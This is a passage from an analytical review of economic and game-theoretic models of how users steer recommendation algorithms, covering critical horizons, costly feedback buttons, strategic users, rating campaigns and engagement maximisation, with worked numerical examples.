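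Shirali's Corollary 5.4 states that a calm-seeker has constant regret if and only if her horizon exceeds the critical one. The "only if" part needs some care, because in a large enough majority even short-sighted calm-seekers get calm music from the start and have nothing to regret. The proof relies on there being some mix of users in which foresight is necessary, for instance one with few calm-seekers. The result is therefore best read as saying which users can avoid growing regret whatever the mix. (The printed proof also has b in two places where the argument requires a, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

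### Long horizons go with small losses

Shirali concludes that the critical horizon can be long and that the burden on users can be substantial. But the horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally rewarding, and then the user loses little at each interaction by not steering.

| Reward from a as a share of the reward from b | Critical horizon (interactions) | Loss per interaction from not steering, as a share of the reward from b |
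|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

The loss is always one divided by the critical horizon. So a listener who looks five interactions ahead and decides against steering loses at most 20% of what calm music would give her, because if she were losing more, steering would have been worth it to her. A listener who looks ten interactions ahead and doesn't steer loses at most 10%.

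If she loses 1% per interaction, her losses over a thousand interactions add up to the value of ten interactions with calm music. Still, if the model is right, people who look even a few steps ahead will escape the worst content, and the content they fail to escape is content they like nearly as much as the alternative. That is a much milder problem than the one people usually complain about with feeds.

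It is mild because the model makes steering easy in several ways. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply or an extension, but older game theory results and several 2026 papers are relevant to the model's assumptions.

### If one refusal is not enough

A single refusal works because the algorithm has complete information about everyone's strategies and singer-seekers never refuse the singer. In reality, a singer-seeker may skip a song because the phone rings. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the player's estimates, that people who want the singer skip one of the singer's songs one time in ten and people who want calm do so seven times in ten. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the listener wants calm by seven. If the probability that she wants calm starts at 1%, one refusal raises it to about 7%, a second to 33% and a third to 78%. She would need to refuse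 three times if the player switches when the probability reaches two thirds.

The calculation of the critical horizon is easy to extend. If she needs k refusals in a row, she gets nothing for k interactions and calm music after that, so steering pays only if

γ^k > r(a)/r(b).

With rewards of 1 and 0.8, three refusals raise the critical horizon from 5 to about 14, and ten refusals raise it to about 45. Each additional refusal adds about 4.5 interactions to the horizon.

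This also removes the limit on her losses. A listener who looks five interactions ahead has γ = 0.8. If she needs ten refusals, steering is worthwhile only if the singer is worth less than 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what calm music is worth to her. She could be losing about 89% of the value of calm music at every interaction and still find that steering isn't worthwhile. The size of the burden therefore depends heavily on how fast the algorithm reacts to a refusal.

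Game theorists have studied a similar problem under the name of reputation. A player would like to commit to an action but can't, so she has to convince others that she will take it by taking it repeatedly. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) showed that a patient enough player can do almost as well as if she could commit. The others only have to believe at the start that there is some chance, however small, that she is the kind of player who always takes that action.

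Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains why a player needs only a limited number of rounds to convince others. Each time she takes the action when they thought it unlikely, the probability they assign to her being committed rises by at least a certain factor. That probability can't exceed 1, so she can surprise them only so many times. If they start at 1% and respond as she wants once they think the action at least 50% likely, she loses at most six rounds. If they start at 0.01%, she loses at most 13. For the listener, six lost rounds would mean a critical horizon of about 27, and 13 would mean about 59.

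So a more unusual user needs more patience, but the amount she needs grows slowly. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, adds that people who see only a noisy signal of the player's actions still become convinced eventually, but this may take a while. A platform that records a skip without knowing the reason also sees only a noisy signal.

These results are for a patient player who faces a series of short-sighted opponents. A platform isn't short-sighted, and Wolitzky warns that the result can fail when the opponent also looks ahead. One reason is that the opponent may suspect that the player will turn on him as soon as he gives her what she wants. The company behind a music app has little reason to suspect this, since a listener who wants calm music has no reason to turn it down. But the more hopeful results for two long-lived players generally require the one building the reputation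 to be much more patient than the other, and a listener who looks five songs ahead is unlikely to be more patient than the company.

A user can benefit from moving first even if the algorithm doesn't know her strategy in advance. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) considers a player facing a learning algorithm that, averaged over time, does about as well as the best single choice in hindsight. Over enough rounds, the player can guarantee an average payoff as close as she likes to what she would get by moving first with a known strategy.

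This supports Shirali's order of play in the long run but gives little information about the first few interactions, which matter most to a short-sighted user. If the number of rounds she lost to the learning were the square root of the total, for example, she would lose 10 of the first 100 rounds and 100 of the first 10,000. The average loss would shrink from 10% to 1%, but a user with a horizon of five would give up long before she noticed the improvement.

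### If system 2 doesn't control entry

In the model, steering is hard only when the user places a positive value on the tempting item. Otherwise the threshold r(a)/r(b) is zero or negative, and anyone who looks ahead at all will refuse the item. This is a strange account of temptation, since a person may consider a feed a complete waste of time and still open it several times an hour. The model rules this out because it gives system 2 full control over whether she engages.

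*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that such control is unrealistic. It claims that even people who fully understand how an engagement-driven feed affects them are not protected from it, and that protecting them requires constraints on the feed's design. This claim is part of a general framework, so the paper doesn't show how often people fail to refuse something they want to refuse.

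The model does show how often a user can fail and still steer the algorithm. Suppose the listener's system 1 sometimes accepts the singer before her system 2 can step in. If this happens only occasionally, it does limited harm, because she refuses the next time, the player switches, and her critical horizon stays the same. But an accepted offer leads to ten songs from the singer and only five of calm music. If she accepts the singer more than half the time, offering the singer therefore yields more than five songs on average, even when the algorithm assigns 100% probability to her wanting calm. The algorithm will then keep offering the singer, and looking further ahead won't help her.

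If the singer kept her listening for 50 songs instead of ten, she would be in this position as soon as she slipped more than one time in ten. The more gripping the content, the more reliably she has to refuse it, and gripping content is presumably also the hardest to refuse. For someone with poor control over what she opens, this is a more serious obstacle than a short horizon. It applies even in the case that looked easiest, where the tempting content is worth nothing to her.

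### What the two sides need to know

Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and can work out how the algorithm will respond. Doubts about the response make steering less attractive. Suppose the listener thinks a refusal has only a 50% chance of changing anything, and she will go back to accepting the singer if it doesn't. This halves her expected gain from refusing but not what she gives up, so her critical horizon rises from 5 interactions to 9. If she thinks the chance is 25%, the horizon rises to 17.

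Such doubts are reasonable. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) describes current feeds as opaque and confusing to users, and notes that platforms may not want to explain them because explanations would make them easier to game. Still, according to the paper, people can learn to predict an algorithm whose behaviour matches their expectations or departs from them in a consistent way. On social media they see so much of an algorithm's behaviour that a few wrong predictions needn't stop them from forming an accurate picture of it. A listener who has seen one skip change her recommendations may need less persuading to skip again.

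The algorithm needs to know less than one might expect. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders can't infer second-order preferences (preferences about which of one's desires to act on) from behaviour. A recommender could hardly take them into account without asking its users. This seems to conflict with the model, in which one refusal is enough to get the listener what her system 2 wants.

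But the algorithm's rule uses only how often each type accepts each item and how long it then listens, not the rewards r. After a refusal, the player offers calm music because offering the singer again would produce too little listening. It has no estimate of what calm music is worth to her, and it would respond the same way to someone who disliked the singer's voice. She can therefore steer the algorithm even though it has no information about her second-order preferences.

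This works as long as what she wants is among the things the algorithm would try next. With two items, refusing one is the same as asking for the other. But a real music player has millions of songs, and a listener who wanted something few others ask for, such as recordings of rain, might still have to refuse many more songs after ruling out the singer.

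## Theory: how a small costly signal shortens the horizon

In the basic game, the listener can show that she wants calm music only by turning the singer down, giving up the 0.8 she would have got from the singer. Shirali then adds a button. Pressing it has a fixed cost to the user, c, and no direct benefit, but the algorithm observes the press. An act like this is called a costly signal. In the running example, it can shorten the critical horizon from 5 interactions to 3.5.

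### Payments that nobody receives

The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they privately know. The usual tool is payment, because people have less reason to exaggerate how much they want something if they have to pay for it. In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008), Hartline and Roughgarden point out that payments are unpopular or impractical in many computer systems, but that these systems can usually degrade their service instead. For example, a network can delay traffic, and an anti-spam system can require senders to perform some computation. Hartline and Roughgarden call this money burning because the user loses something that nobody else gains.

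Burning a payment can cost more than the information it reveals is worth. Suppose two people want the only free place on a network, and it is worth 10 to one and 2 to the other. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid of 2. If that payment is burnt, the two are left with 8 between them, while a lottery would leave them with 6 on average. But if the place is worth 5 to the second person, the auction leaves them with 5 and a lottery would leave them with 7.5 on average. The auction does better only if one person values the place more than three times as much as the other.

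Refusing the singer is also a form of money burning. The listener gives up 0.8 and the platform gives up some listening time so that the algorithm can learn one fact about the listener. A button might convey the same fact with a smaller loss.

### Pressing the button and listening anyway

At each offer, the listener now decides whether to accept the item and whether to press the button. She can do both, so she no longer has to give up the song to show the player what type she is. Shirali assumes that nobody presses the button when offered their favourite item. Singer-seekers never press it when the singer comes up, so a single press at that point identifies the listener as a calm-seeker.

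Besides being identified, she has to accept the singer less than half the time, as in the basic game, or the singer remains the more profitable offer. Shirali writes this limit as α(a)/α(b), where α is one divided by the average length of engagement with an item. With averages of ten songs for the singer and five for calm music, α(a) is 0.1 and α(b) is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.5.

Theorem 6.2 covers the case where calm-seekers are too few to get calm music from the start and c is less than r(a)·α(a)/α(b). A listener who looks far enough ahead should press the button whenever the singer comes up, and accept the singer with a probability just below α(a)/α(b). A listener who doesn't should accept every time and never press. (Corollary 6.3 restates this with the inequality the wrong way round, so that far-sighted users refuse the singer altogether and short-sighted users press the button. The proof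 supports the theorem.)

Suppose pressing reduces the listener's utility by 0.1. Accepting the singer just under half the time is worth about 0.4 to her, so the interaction in which she presses is worth 0.3 on average. Refusing outright would be worth nothing. Calm music follows whether she presses or refuses.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Always accepts the singer | Refuses the singer once | Presses and accepts about half the time |
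|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |

The button matters most to the listener with a horizon of 4, because she finds it worthwhile to press the button but not to refuse the singer. The listener with a horizon of 10 would have steered without the button, so it gives only a one-time saving of 0.3.

### The new critical horizon

Pressing is better than always accepting if the user's effective horizon is longer than

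[r(b) − (r(a)·α(a)/α(b) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a)).

As before, r(a) and r(b) are her rewards from the singer and from calm music. The inner bracket is her reward from the singer times the share of offers she can accept, minus the cost of pressing. This is what she gets on average from the interaction in which she presses. If the bracket is zero, the formula gives the old critical horizon. With the listener's numbers, the formula gives [1 − (0.4 − 0.1)] / 0.2 = 3.5.

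The result depends heavily on how gripping the singer is. The next table keeps the rewards at 1 and 0.8.

| Time the singer holds her, relative to calm music | Limit on the share of offers she can accept | Critical horizon if c = 0.1 | Critical horizon if pressing is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 80% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 50% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 times | 20% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 8 times | 12.5% | 5 | 4.5 |
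| 10 times | 10% | 5 (button not worth pressing) | 4.6 |

The button helps least when temptation is strongest, because the longer the singer holds her attention, the more often she has to refuse and the less she can enjoy while she signals. Once c exceeds r(a)·α(a)/α(b), she does better by refusing without using the button.

Shirali concludes that even a small costly signal can significantly reduce the burden. That holds for mildly gripping content, but the proportional cut in the horizon is always smaller than α(a)/α(b). If an item holds people ten times as long as the alternative, a button of this kind can shorten the horizon only by less than a tenth.

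The button also does little for someone who gets almost nothing from the tempting item. If the singer were worth only 0.2 to the listener, half of that value would just cover the cost of pressing. She would hardly need the button, though, because her critical horizon would be only 1.25 without it.

Users who still don't steer lose somewhat less than before. For a listener who looks five interactions ahead, with c = 0.1 and a singer who holds her twice as long, the most she could lose per interaction falls from 20% of the value of calm music to about 13%.

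### What the platform's incentives cost her

If the platform switched to calm music after any press, whether or not this was profitable, the listener could press and still enjoy the singer in full one last time. Her critical horizon would then be 1 + c/(r(b) − r(a)), or 1.5 interactions, however gripping the singer was. It is instead 3.5, two interactions longer, because the platform does not act on what it has learned unless she also makes the singer less profitable.

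This relies more heavily on the assumption that users commit to their habits. Once she has pressed, she would be better off accepting the singer with certainty, since the press has already identified her. But if all calm-seekers did this, the platform would learn that they accept the singer anyway and would have no reason to switch.

The button doesn't help calm-seekers who are already numerous enough to get calm music from the start, and it doesn't change the majority they need. The paper's inequality implies that pressing shrinks the steerable set, although Shirali writes that it can enlarge it. In the earlier example where 80% of users are calm-seekers, they could accept the singer up to two times in seven and still get calm music from the start. If they also press whenever the singer comes up, the limit falls to one time in four. This is because, when calm-seekers always press, a single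 offer of the singer reveals which users want calm music, so opening with the singer is less risky for the player.

### Would a free button do as well?

Economists call a message that costs nothing to send "cheap talk". *Issues in Communication Game* explains that such a message can be informative only if the response the sender wants depends on her type. Job applicants all want a high salary, so an employer learns nothing when they call themselves competent. In Michael Spence's 1973 account, they signal competence through education instead, which works if studying is harder for the less competent. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) studies a game in which every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. Messages are uninformative there if they are free, but any difference between types in the cost of sending them, however small, makes them partly informative.

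In the listener's case, though, a free button would be believable, because calm-seekers and singer-seekers want different things. A singer-seeker who pressed it would get calm music, which she likes less, so she has no reason to lie. A free button would also be better for the listener than a costly one, since her critical horizon would be 3 at c = 0. In this model, she benefits from being able to send a message without giving up the song, and the cost of the message is only a drawback. Shirali also mentions a challenging task as a way for users to show effort, but with honest users the challenge would just lengthen the horizon.

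Making the button inconvenient can be useful if people have other reasons to press it. Suppose it also skipped an advertisement. Singer-seekers who think only about the next few minutes might press it to avoid the advertisement, and the player would then learn less from each press. Making the button more inconvenient than the advertisement would deter them.

People may also want to influence what others see. If the player pooled everyone's presses, fans of a rival could use a free button to suppress the singer's songs. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* analyses groups who inflate their ratings to change recommendations. It shows that a platform that counts ratings as engagement can gain from this, so it may have little reason to stop them.

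A costly signal may not benefit the sender, even when it makes messages believable. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) gives the example of a seller who wants every buyer to think well of a product. Burning money can persuade buyers where free talk can't, but it leaves the seller no better off than the best outcome with free talk. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (2024) raises the same concern, that the sender may burn everything she gains from being believed. For a music player, removing the other reasons to press a button, such as skipping an advertisement, would probably be better than making the button credible by burdening honest listeners.

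### From the model to real buttons

The button works only if the platform records the press and uses it in ranking, as some platforms do. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the ranking formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback such as "not interested", though platforms change such weights often. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that pressing "Not Interested" on TikTok usually reduced videos on a topic more than skipping them did.

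The effect can also be weak. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a randomised experiment on YouTube in which a browser extension sent different kinds of feedback on participants' behalf. "Not interested" only slightly reduced recommendations similar to the rejected video, and even the most effective control prevented fewer than half of them.

Some evidence suggests that acting on negative feedback can benefit a platform. In *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues built a system that predicts which videos a user will dislike and why. When they deployed it on a commercial video platform, average watch time rose by 6.2% and the rate of fast skips fell by 9.4%. However, people who skip a video quickly give the platform little watch time anyway, so both sides gain if it shows them something else. The listener, in contrast, stays with the singer for a long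 time, and the experiment doesn't show that a platform would profit from removing content that people dislike on reflection but keep watching.

A real press is also harder to interpret than one in a two-item model. Chen and colleagues describe a user who likes food videos but objects to one of people barbecuing rabbits, so suppressing all food videos would be the wrong response. *CoNRec* (2026), which uses a language model to predict dislikes, reports that the next item a user rejects matches her main dislike only 7% of the time. The algorithm may therefore need several presses before it responds.

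If the listener has to press n times and can accept the singer about half the time during that period, she gets 0.3 from each of the first n interactions and 1 from each one after that. Steering is worthwhile if γ^n is greater than (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. Three presses require a horizon of about 9 interactions, compared with 14 for three outright refusals. Ten presses require about 30, compared with 45 for ten refusals.

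She may need fewer presses than refusals, though, because people skip songs for many reasons but seldom press a button by accident. Suppose calm-seekers press it seven times in ten when the singer comes up, and singer-seekers one time in a hundred. Each press then multiplies the odds that she wants calm music by 70. Starting from 1%, two presses raise the probability to 98%, while two skips raised it only to 33% in the earlier example. Two presses require a horizon of about 6.5, less than half of what three refusals require. Making the button take a little effort to press may therefore be useful here, if it keeps careless presses rare.

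But people have to use the button, and they seldom do. Chen and colleagues put explicit signals, such as dislikes and comments, at about 0.3% of all interactions. People give more feedback when it is convenient. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, and Mozilla gave some participants a button that took one. Participants with the button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those without it. This difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much. Among participants who had sent feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

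In the model, sometimes forgetting the button lengthens the listener's critical horizon only slightly. If she remembers it half the time, the horizon rises from 3.5 to 4, and if she remembers it one time in five, it rises to 4.5. These figures assume that she still turns the singer down about half the time, and a refusal also identifies her.

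## Theory: how other users change the cost of steering

In Shirali's model, the listener hears calm music from the start only if enough other people refuse the singer at work. In one example, that meant two thirds of all users. Other people also affect how much the player learns from each thing she does, because it interprets her behaviour by comparing it with theirs.

In the earlier example, three skips were enough to make the player switch because calm-seekers skipped the singer seven times as often as singer-seekers did. If singer-seekers start skipping the singer more, to keep their own mix varied, and reach half the rate of calm-seekers, each skip only doubles the odds that the listener wants calm. She then needs eight skips to make the player switch, and her critical horizon rises from about 14 interactions to about 36, although neither her tastes nor the player's method has changed.

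### Exaggerated tastes

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that this comparison can create work for users even when their preferences are consistent and the platform's goals match theirs exactly. Users in the model have no impulsive system 1 to plan around, so any effort they make comes from the need to stand out from other users.

The platform first commits to a policy, a rule for turning a viewing record into recommendations. In a trial phase (the "cold start"), the user sees a random mix of content and decides how much of each kind to watch. The platform then recommends one kind based on what she watched. Watching something she likes is worth 1 to her, watching something she dislikes is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. A user who thought only about the trial would watch exactly what she liked.

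The researchers prove that this honest behaviour often breaks down when the platform takes viewing records at face value. At least some users will do better by distorting what they watch if the platform serves at least two kinds of content, nobody is indifferent between them, and users care enough about later recommendations.

In the paper's main example, with labels added, a video app offers football, comedy and hiking. The majority likes all the football, 90% of the comedy and none of the hiking. The minority likes 90% of the comedy, 90% of the hiking and no football. The trial lasts one video on average, and later recommendations count twice as much as the trial. The platform recommends hiking to anyone who watched a hiking video or watched nothing, and football to everyone else.

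A hiking fan who watches a comedy but happens to see no hiking video will therefore get football, which she never likes. She can avoid this by skipping all comedy during the trial.

| | Watches the comedy she likes | Skips all comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment in the trial | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of getting football afterwards | 19% | 0% |
| Expected enjoyment afterwards | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| Total | 2.05 | 2.10 |

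So she gives up half her enjoyment in the trial to protect her later recommendations. If the trial counts as one interaction, her effective horizon is 3, and skipping comedy is worthwhile only if her horizon is longer than about 2.7. Her choice is much like the listener's choice about the singer, except that the hiking fan has no self-control problem and the platform's goals align with hers.

Hiking fans partly cause their own problem. The platform treats watching comedy as a sign of a football fan only because other hiking fans have stopped watching it. If everyone watched what they liked, watching comedy wouldn't help the platform tell the two groups apart, and it could safely show comedy to people whose tastes were unclear. Hiking fans would then get 2.4 in total instead of 2.1. Football fans would benefit too, because when hiking fans avoid comedy, the 53% of football fans who watch nothing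 in the short trial get hiking videos afterwards.

Haupt and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups of users. When members of one group distort what they watch, each would be at least as well off if the others in the group stopped.

In the paper's example, hiking fans also watch every hiking video, including the ones they dislike, and so behave more like a stereotype than they really are. Under the policy described above, this doesn't pay, because skipping comedy already guarantees them hiking. It would pay under a stricter policy that gave hiking only to people who had watched some and football to everyone else. (The paper's formula for the size of the minority also seems to contain a sign error. It gives about 57% of users, while Bayes' rule gives about 43%.)

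### Three interventions

A platform that anticipated these distortions would do at least as well as one that assumed viewing records reflect people's real tastes. But it would need to know those tastes, and most of its data comes from people who may be misrepresenting them. The paper therefore proposes three interventions that require less knowledge.

One option is to treat the minority as larger than it appears in the data, for example by duplicating its members' records when training the recommender. A user with an ambiguous record is then more likely to be recommended hiking, so hiking fans have less need to make their preference clear. But more football fans will be recommended hiking by mistake, and users as a whole may end up worse off.

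Another is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises to ignore certain viewing and tells users so. If comedy didn't count, hiking fans could watch it freely. But the platform would lose some evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that hiking fans may get worse recommendations later. They argue that such promises can never lead to a worse equilibrium, because taking options away from the platform can't create new equilibria. In games in general, however, removing an option can create a new equilibrium, because the platform may no longer be able to move away from an outcome it would otherwise have left.

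The platform can also change which videos it shows in the trial. It should prefer videos that people enjoy more and that also divide opinion more, since differing reactions reveal more about each user's tastes. But it will often have to choose between the two. Nearly everyone likes comedy, so it reveals little, while football and hiking videos identify people quickly but bore many of them.

Haupt and colleagues also note that with buttons and likes, users don't have to choose between enjoying a video now and getting good recommendations later. The button in Shirali's model has the same advantage, although the listener must still refuse the singer about half the time.

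### Hiding a taste from a crude algorithm

A user may also have to distort her behaviour because the platform has no category that fits her. In an example by Cen and colleagues, a platform sorts films into horror and comedy and recognises three kinds of user: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. The user likes most horror films and a few unusual comedies. If she clicks on one of those comedies, the platform rules out "only horror" and eventually gives her an even mix.

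Suppose she likes 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies. With an even mix, she likes half of what she sees. If she ignores every comedy, the platform shows her almost nothing but horror, and she likes about 80% of what she sees, though she misses the few comedies she would have enjoyed. The platform gains too, because it earns from clicks and she now clicks more often.

Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never hurts the platform in this setting, as long as its algorithm stays the same. More generally, strategic behaviour helps the platform when its payoffs are sufficiently aligned with the user's, because the user supplies a hint that the platform would otherwise miss. The music player is different because it loses money when the listener steers.

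Strategic behaviour can also harm a platform that wants to change its algorithm. Suppose the platform decides to show fewer films it rates as toxic, and that these include most of the horror films the user likes and most of the comedies she dislikes. She would then do better to click only on comedies. But the platform has only seen her ignore comedies, so it can't foresee the switch. The paper proves that in such cases the platform may expect clicks to fall when they would actually rise.

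Adding more categories can backfire too. A new category may fit the user's adopted behaviour better than "only horror" does, but come with recommendations she likes less. She then has to find another way to steer, and the platform may end up with fewer clicks than before. Both results are existence proofs, so they show these failures are possible but not how common they are.

A platform might try to get around the problem by relying on behaviour that users don't think to control, such as how fast they scroll past a post. Once users find out, they may start controlling that too. Cen and colleagues recommend algorithms that give users no reason to strategise. They call such an algorithm "κ-trustworthy" if it also guarantees users an average payoff of at least κ.

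### Tastes that are too rare to register

So far, each user has influenced only her own recommendations. Many recommenders also use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people who seem similar. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models this as a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The recommender can't observe every rating, so it keeps the strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest.

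Suppose 100 people give a popular song a rating of 1, four others give a recording of rain a rating of 1, and all other ratings are 0. The strength of each pattern is a singular value of the ratings table, which here equals the square root of the number of people who share the pattern. The song therefore has a strength of 10 and the rain has a strength of 2. If the recommender discards any pattern weaker than 4, it discards the rain and offers the song to all 104 people. If ratings can't go above 1, the four can't change this on their own, no matter how long they keep trying.

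Other users can change what the four are offered. If 20 of the song's fans rate the rain 0.9, its pattern becomes just strong enough for the recommender to keep. The recommender then offers the four rain and still offers the song to everyone else, who rate it higher. Ten helpers would be too few for this to work. Seventy would be too many, because a taste for rain would then look like part of a taste for the song, and the recommender would again offer everyone the song.

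The paper proves a general result along these lines, assuming a majority and a minority with no tastes in common and a niche item whose fans like nothing else. If enough majority users raise their ratings of the item by a suitable amount, the platform recommends it to its fans and nobody's recommendations get worse. Minority users who like other niche items gain nothing. The platform benefits if it values accurate recommendations or counts the extra ratings as engagement.

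The researchers also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to pick two out of four young-adult books for a reader. At least one of its two picks was right for 98.8% of test readers, mostly because it recommended popular books. It did badly for readers who preferred obscure books.

They then altered the training data to simulate a campaign for ten little-read authors. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who liked the most popular books took part. Each added a new book by one of the ten authors to their shelf and interacted with older books by one, three or seven of the authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended these authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who wanted them, depending on the author. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90% for every author,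 and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

The effect is large, but it took a large campaign. The researchers expect that fewer participants would be enough, but training more models to check was too expensive. Each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test data, and the test involved choosing among four books, which is much easier than choosing from a whole catalogue.

### Who leads and who follows

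Haupt and colleagues, like Cen and colleagues, have the platform commit first, while Shirali has users do so.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that which side leads depends on who adjusts faster. It studies algorithms that classify people who can change how they appear, such as a spam filter facing spammers. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, any trick that works today will soon stop working. The spammers then lead, because they have to choose emails that will do well after the filter has reacted.

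Both the faster and the slower side can benefit when the slower side leads. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm predicts an outcome from features that people can inflate to get a higher score. The table gives the result when people can inflate the features by up to 2 units and the size of the features' true effect is 1.

| | Inflation people choose | Average gain in their scores | Prediction loss that inflation adds |
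|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm leads | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the algorithm leads, people inflate their features as much as they can, so the algorithm has to give those features little weight. When people lead, they hold back because they know the algorithm will discount the features if they inflate them too much.

This supports Shirali's order of play, since a music player can change its recommendations within seconds, while a listener's habits may take weeks to change. But the player's method for turning listening into recommendations usually changes more slowly than those habits. A user may therefore lead on the next song but follow on the method used to choose it.

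As a leader, the user needs a habit that she will stick to even when she would rather give in. As a follower, she needs to know the platform's policy, but then she only has to choose what is best for her under it.

### A platform that leaves the user with nothing

Following is at its worst in the model in *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022). The user is fully rational and comes to the platform for information that will help her make a decision. The platform earns from her attention and chooses what she sees, but she can leave whenever she likes.

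In the paper's example, the user must choose between two options that seem equally good. The right choice adds 1 to her payoff, the wrong one subtracts 1, and each unit of time on the platform subtracts 2. She can absorb only so much information at a time, so the platform can show her useful items often if each reveals a little, or less often if each reveals a lot. She stops as soon as she sees a useful item.

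| What the platform offers | Chance that she chooses correctly | Average time spent | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix that is best for her | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Rarer but more informative items | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The mix that holds her attention longest | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |

The platform that maximises engagement keeps her almost four times as long as she would have chosen. She leaves better informed, but the information is worth exactly as much to her as the time she spent getting it, so she is no better off than if she had guessed. Hébert and Zhong prove that this result holds much more generally. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that users could end up with a net benefit of zero, but in their model the cause was an impulsive system 1, whereas the user here makes no mistakes.

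The result requires the platform to know her preferences perfectly and fully control the flow of information, which the researchers describe as the state that platforms are aiming for. With less control, the platform may have to leave her some of the benefit. For example, if items can only change her mind gradually, in some cases the platform's interests coincide with hers and she gets the full benefit.

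The order of play also matters here, because the platform designs its feed first and she can then only stay or leave. If she could commit in advance to leaving unless useful items came as often as she wanted, the platform would have to choose between short visits and none, and she could get the full 0.24. But she would have to leave even when the feed on offer was slightly better than nothing.

### If users don't work out an equilibrium

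Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect strategic behaviour more from content creators than from users. This seems reasonable, because a creator's income may depend on understanding the algorithm, while a user who doesn't understand it only sees some dull videos. It also suggests a broader objection to these models, which is that equilibrium requires each user to make the best response to the platform's policy and to everyone else's behaviour, and few people think this way when they open an app.

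Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real users act on "folk theories", their own informal beliefs about how an algorithm works, which can be wrong. A hiking fan might skip comedy on a platform that ignores comedy anyway, and lose 0.3 without any benefit.

Several results hold even if users don't reason about an equilibrium. In Shirali's model, someone who skips the singer on a friend's advice has the same effect on the player as someone who has calculated their own critical horizon. Similarly, the Goodreads model responded to the altered records without any reader having to predict what others would do.

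Zrnic and colleagues assume only that people learn by trial and error and eventually do about as well as if they had stuck to the best single choice. Under that assumption, people end up, on average, with what they would get as leaders. This may take a very long time. The paper's simulations ran for 50,000 rounds.

Less rational users could do worse than Hébert and Zhong predict. The user in their model breaks even because she correctly judges what the information is worth. The same mathematics applies to a user who overestimates its worth, but she would only think she broke even, and would be worse off than if she had stayed away.

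The objection mainly weakens predictions about what whole groups will do. If few hiking fans think strategically, most of them will keep watching comedy, the platform will have no reason to penalize them for it, and they will avoid the trap described above. The listener is worse off, because without a large group of calm-seekers committed to refusing the singer, she has to refuse the singer herself.

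## Experiments and surveys: do people steer, and how?

In a trial with about 2,000 American smartphone users, described in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found evidence that people use social media more than they want to. They temporarily paid some participants to cut down on apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and gave some a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but having the tool still reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

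A user with consistent preferences has no reason to restrict what she can do tomorrow, so the limits suggest that many participants expected to use social media more than they wanted to. Using a model fitted to their results, the economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people are partly unaware of these problems. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out such users, who may keep opening an app that makes them worse off.

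Participants whom the economists paid to cut down still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. If the same is true of music, a listener who refuses the singer for a few weeks may find refusing, and therefore steering, easier afterwards. Shirali's model doesn't allow for this, because it keeps the listener's interests fixed.

A daily limit reduces the time someone spends on a feed, but the algorithm still selects what they see. Some experimental evidence now suggests that people also try to change what the algorithm shows them.

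### A music player that never adapted

Cen and colleagues built their own music player to test whether people behave strategically. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. About 70% of the final sample used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it. The player chose songs at random from 196 popular songs in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. The researchers changed only what participants believed about the algorithm.

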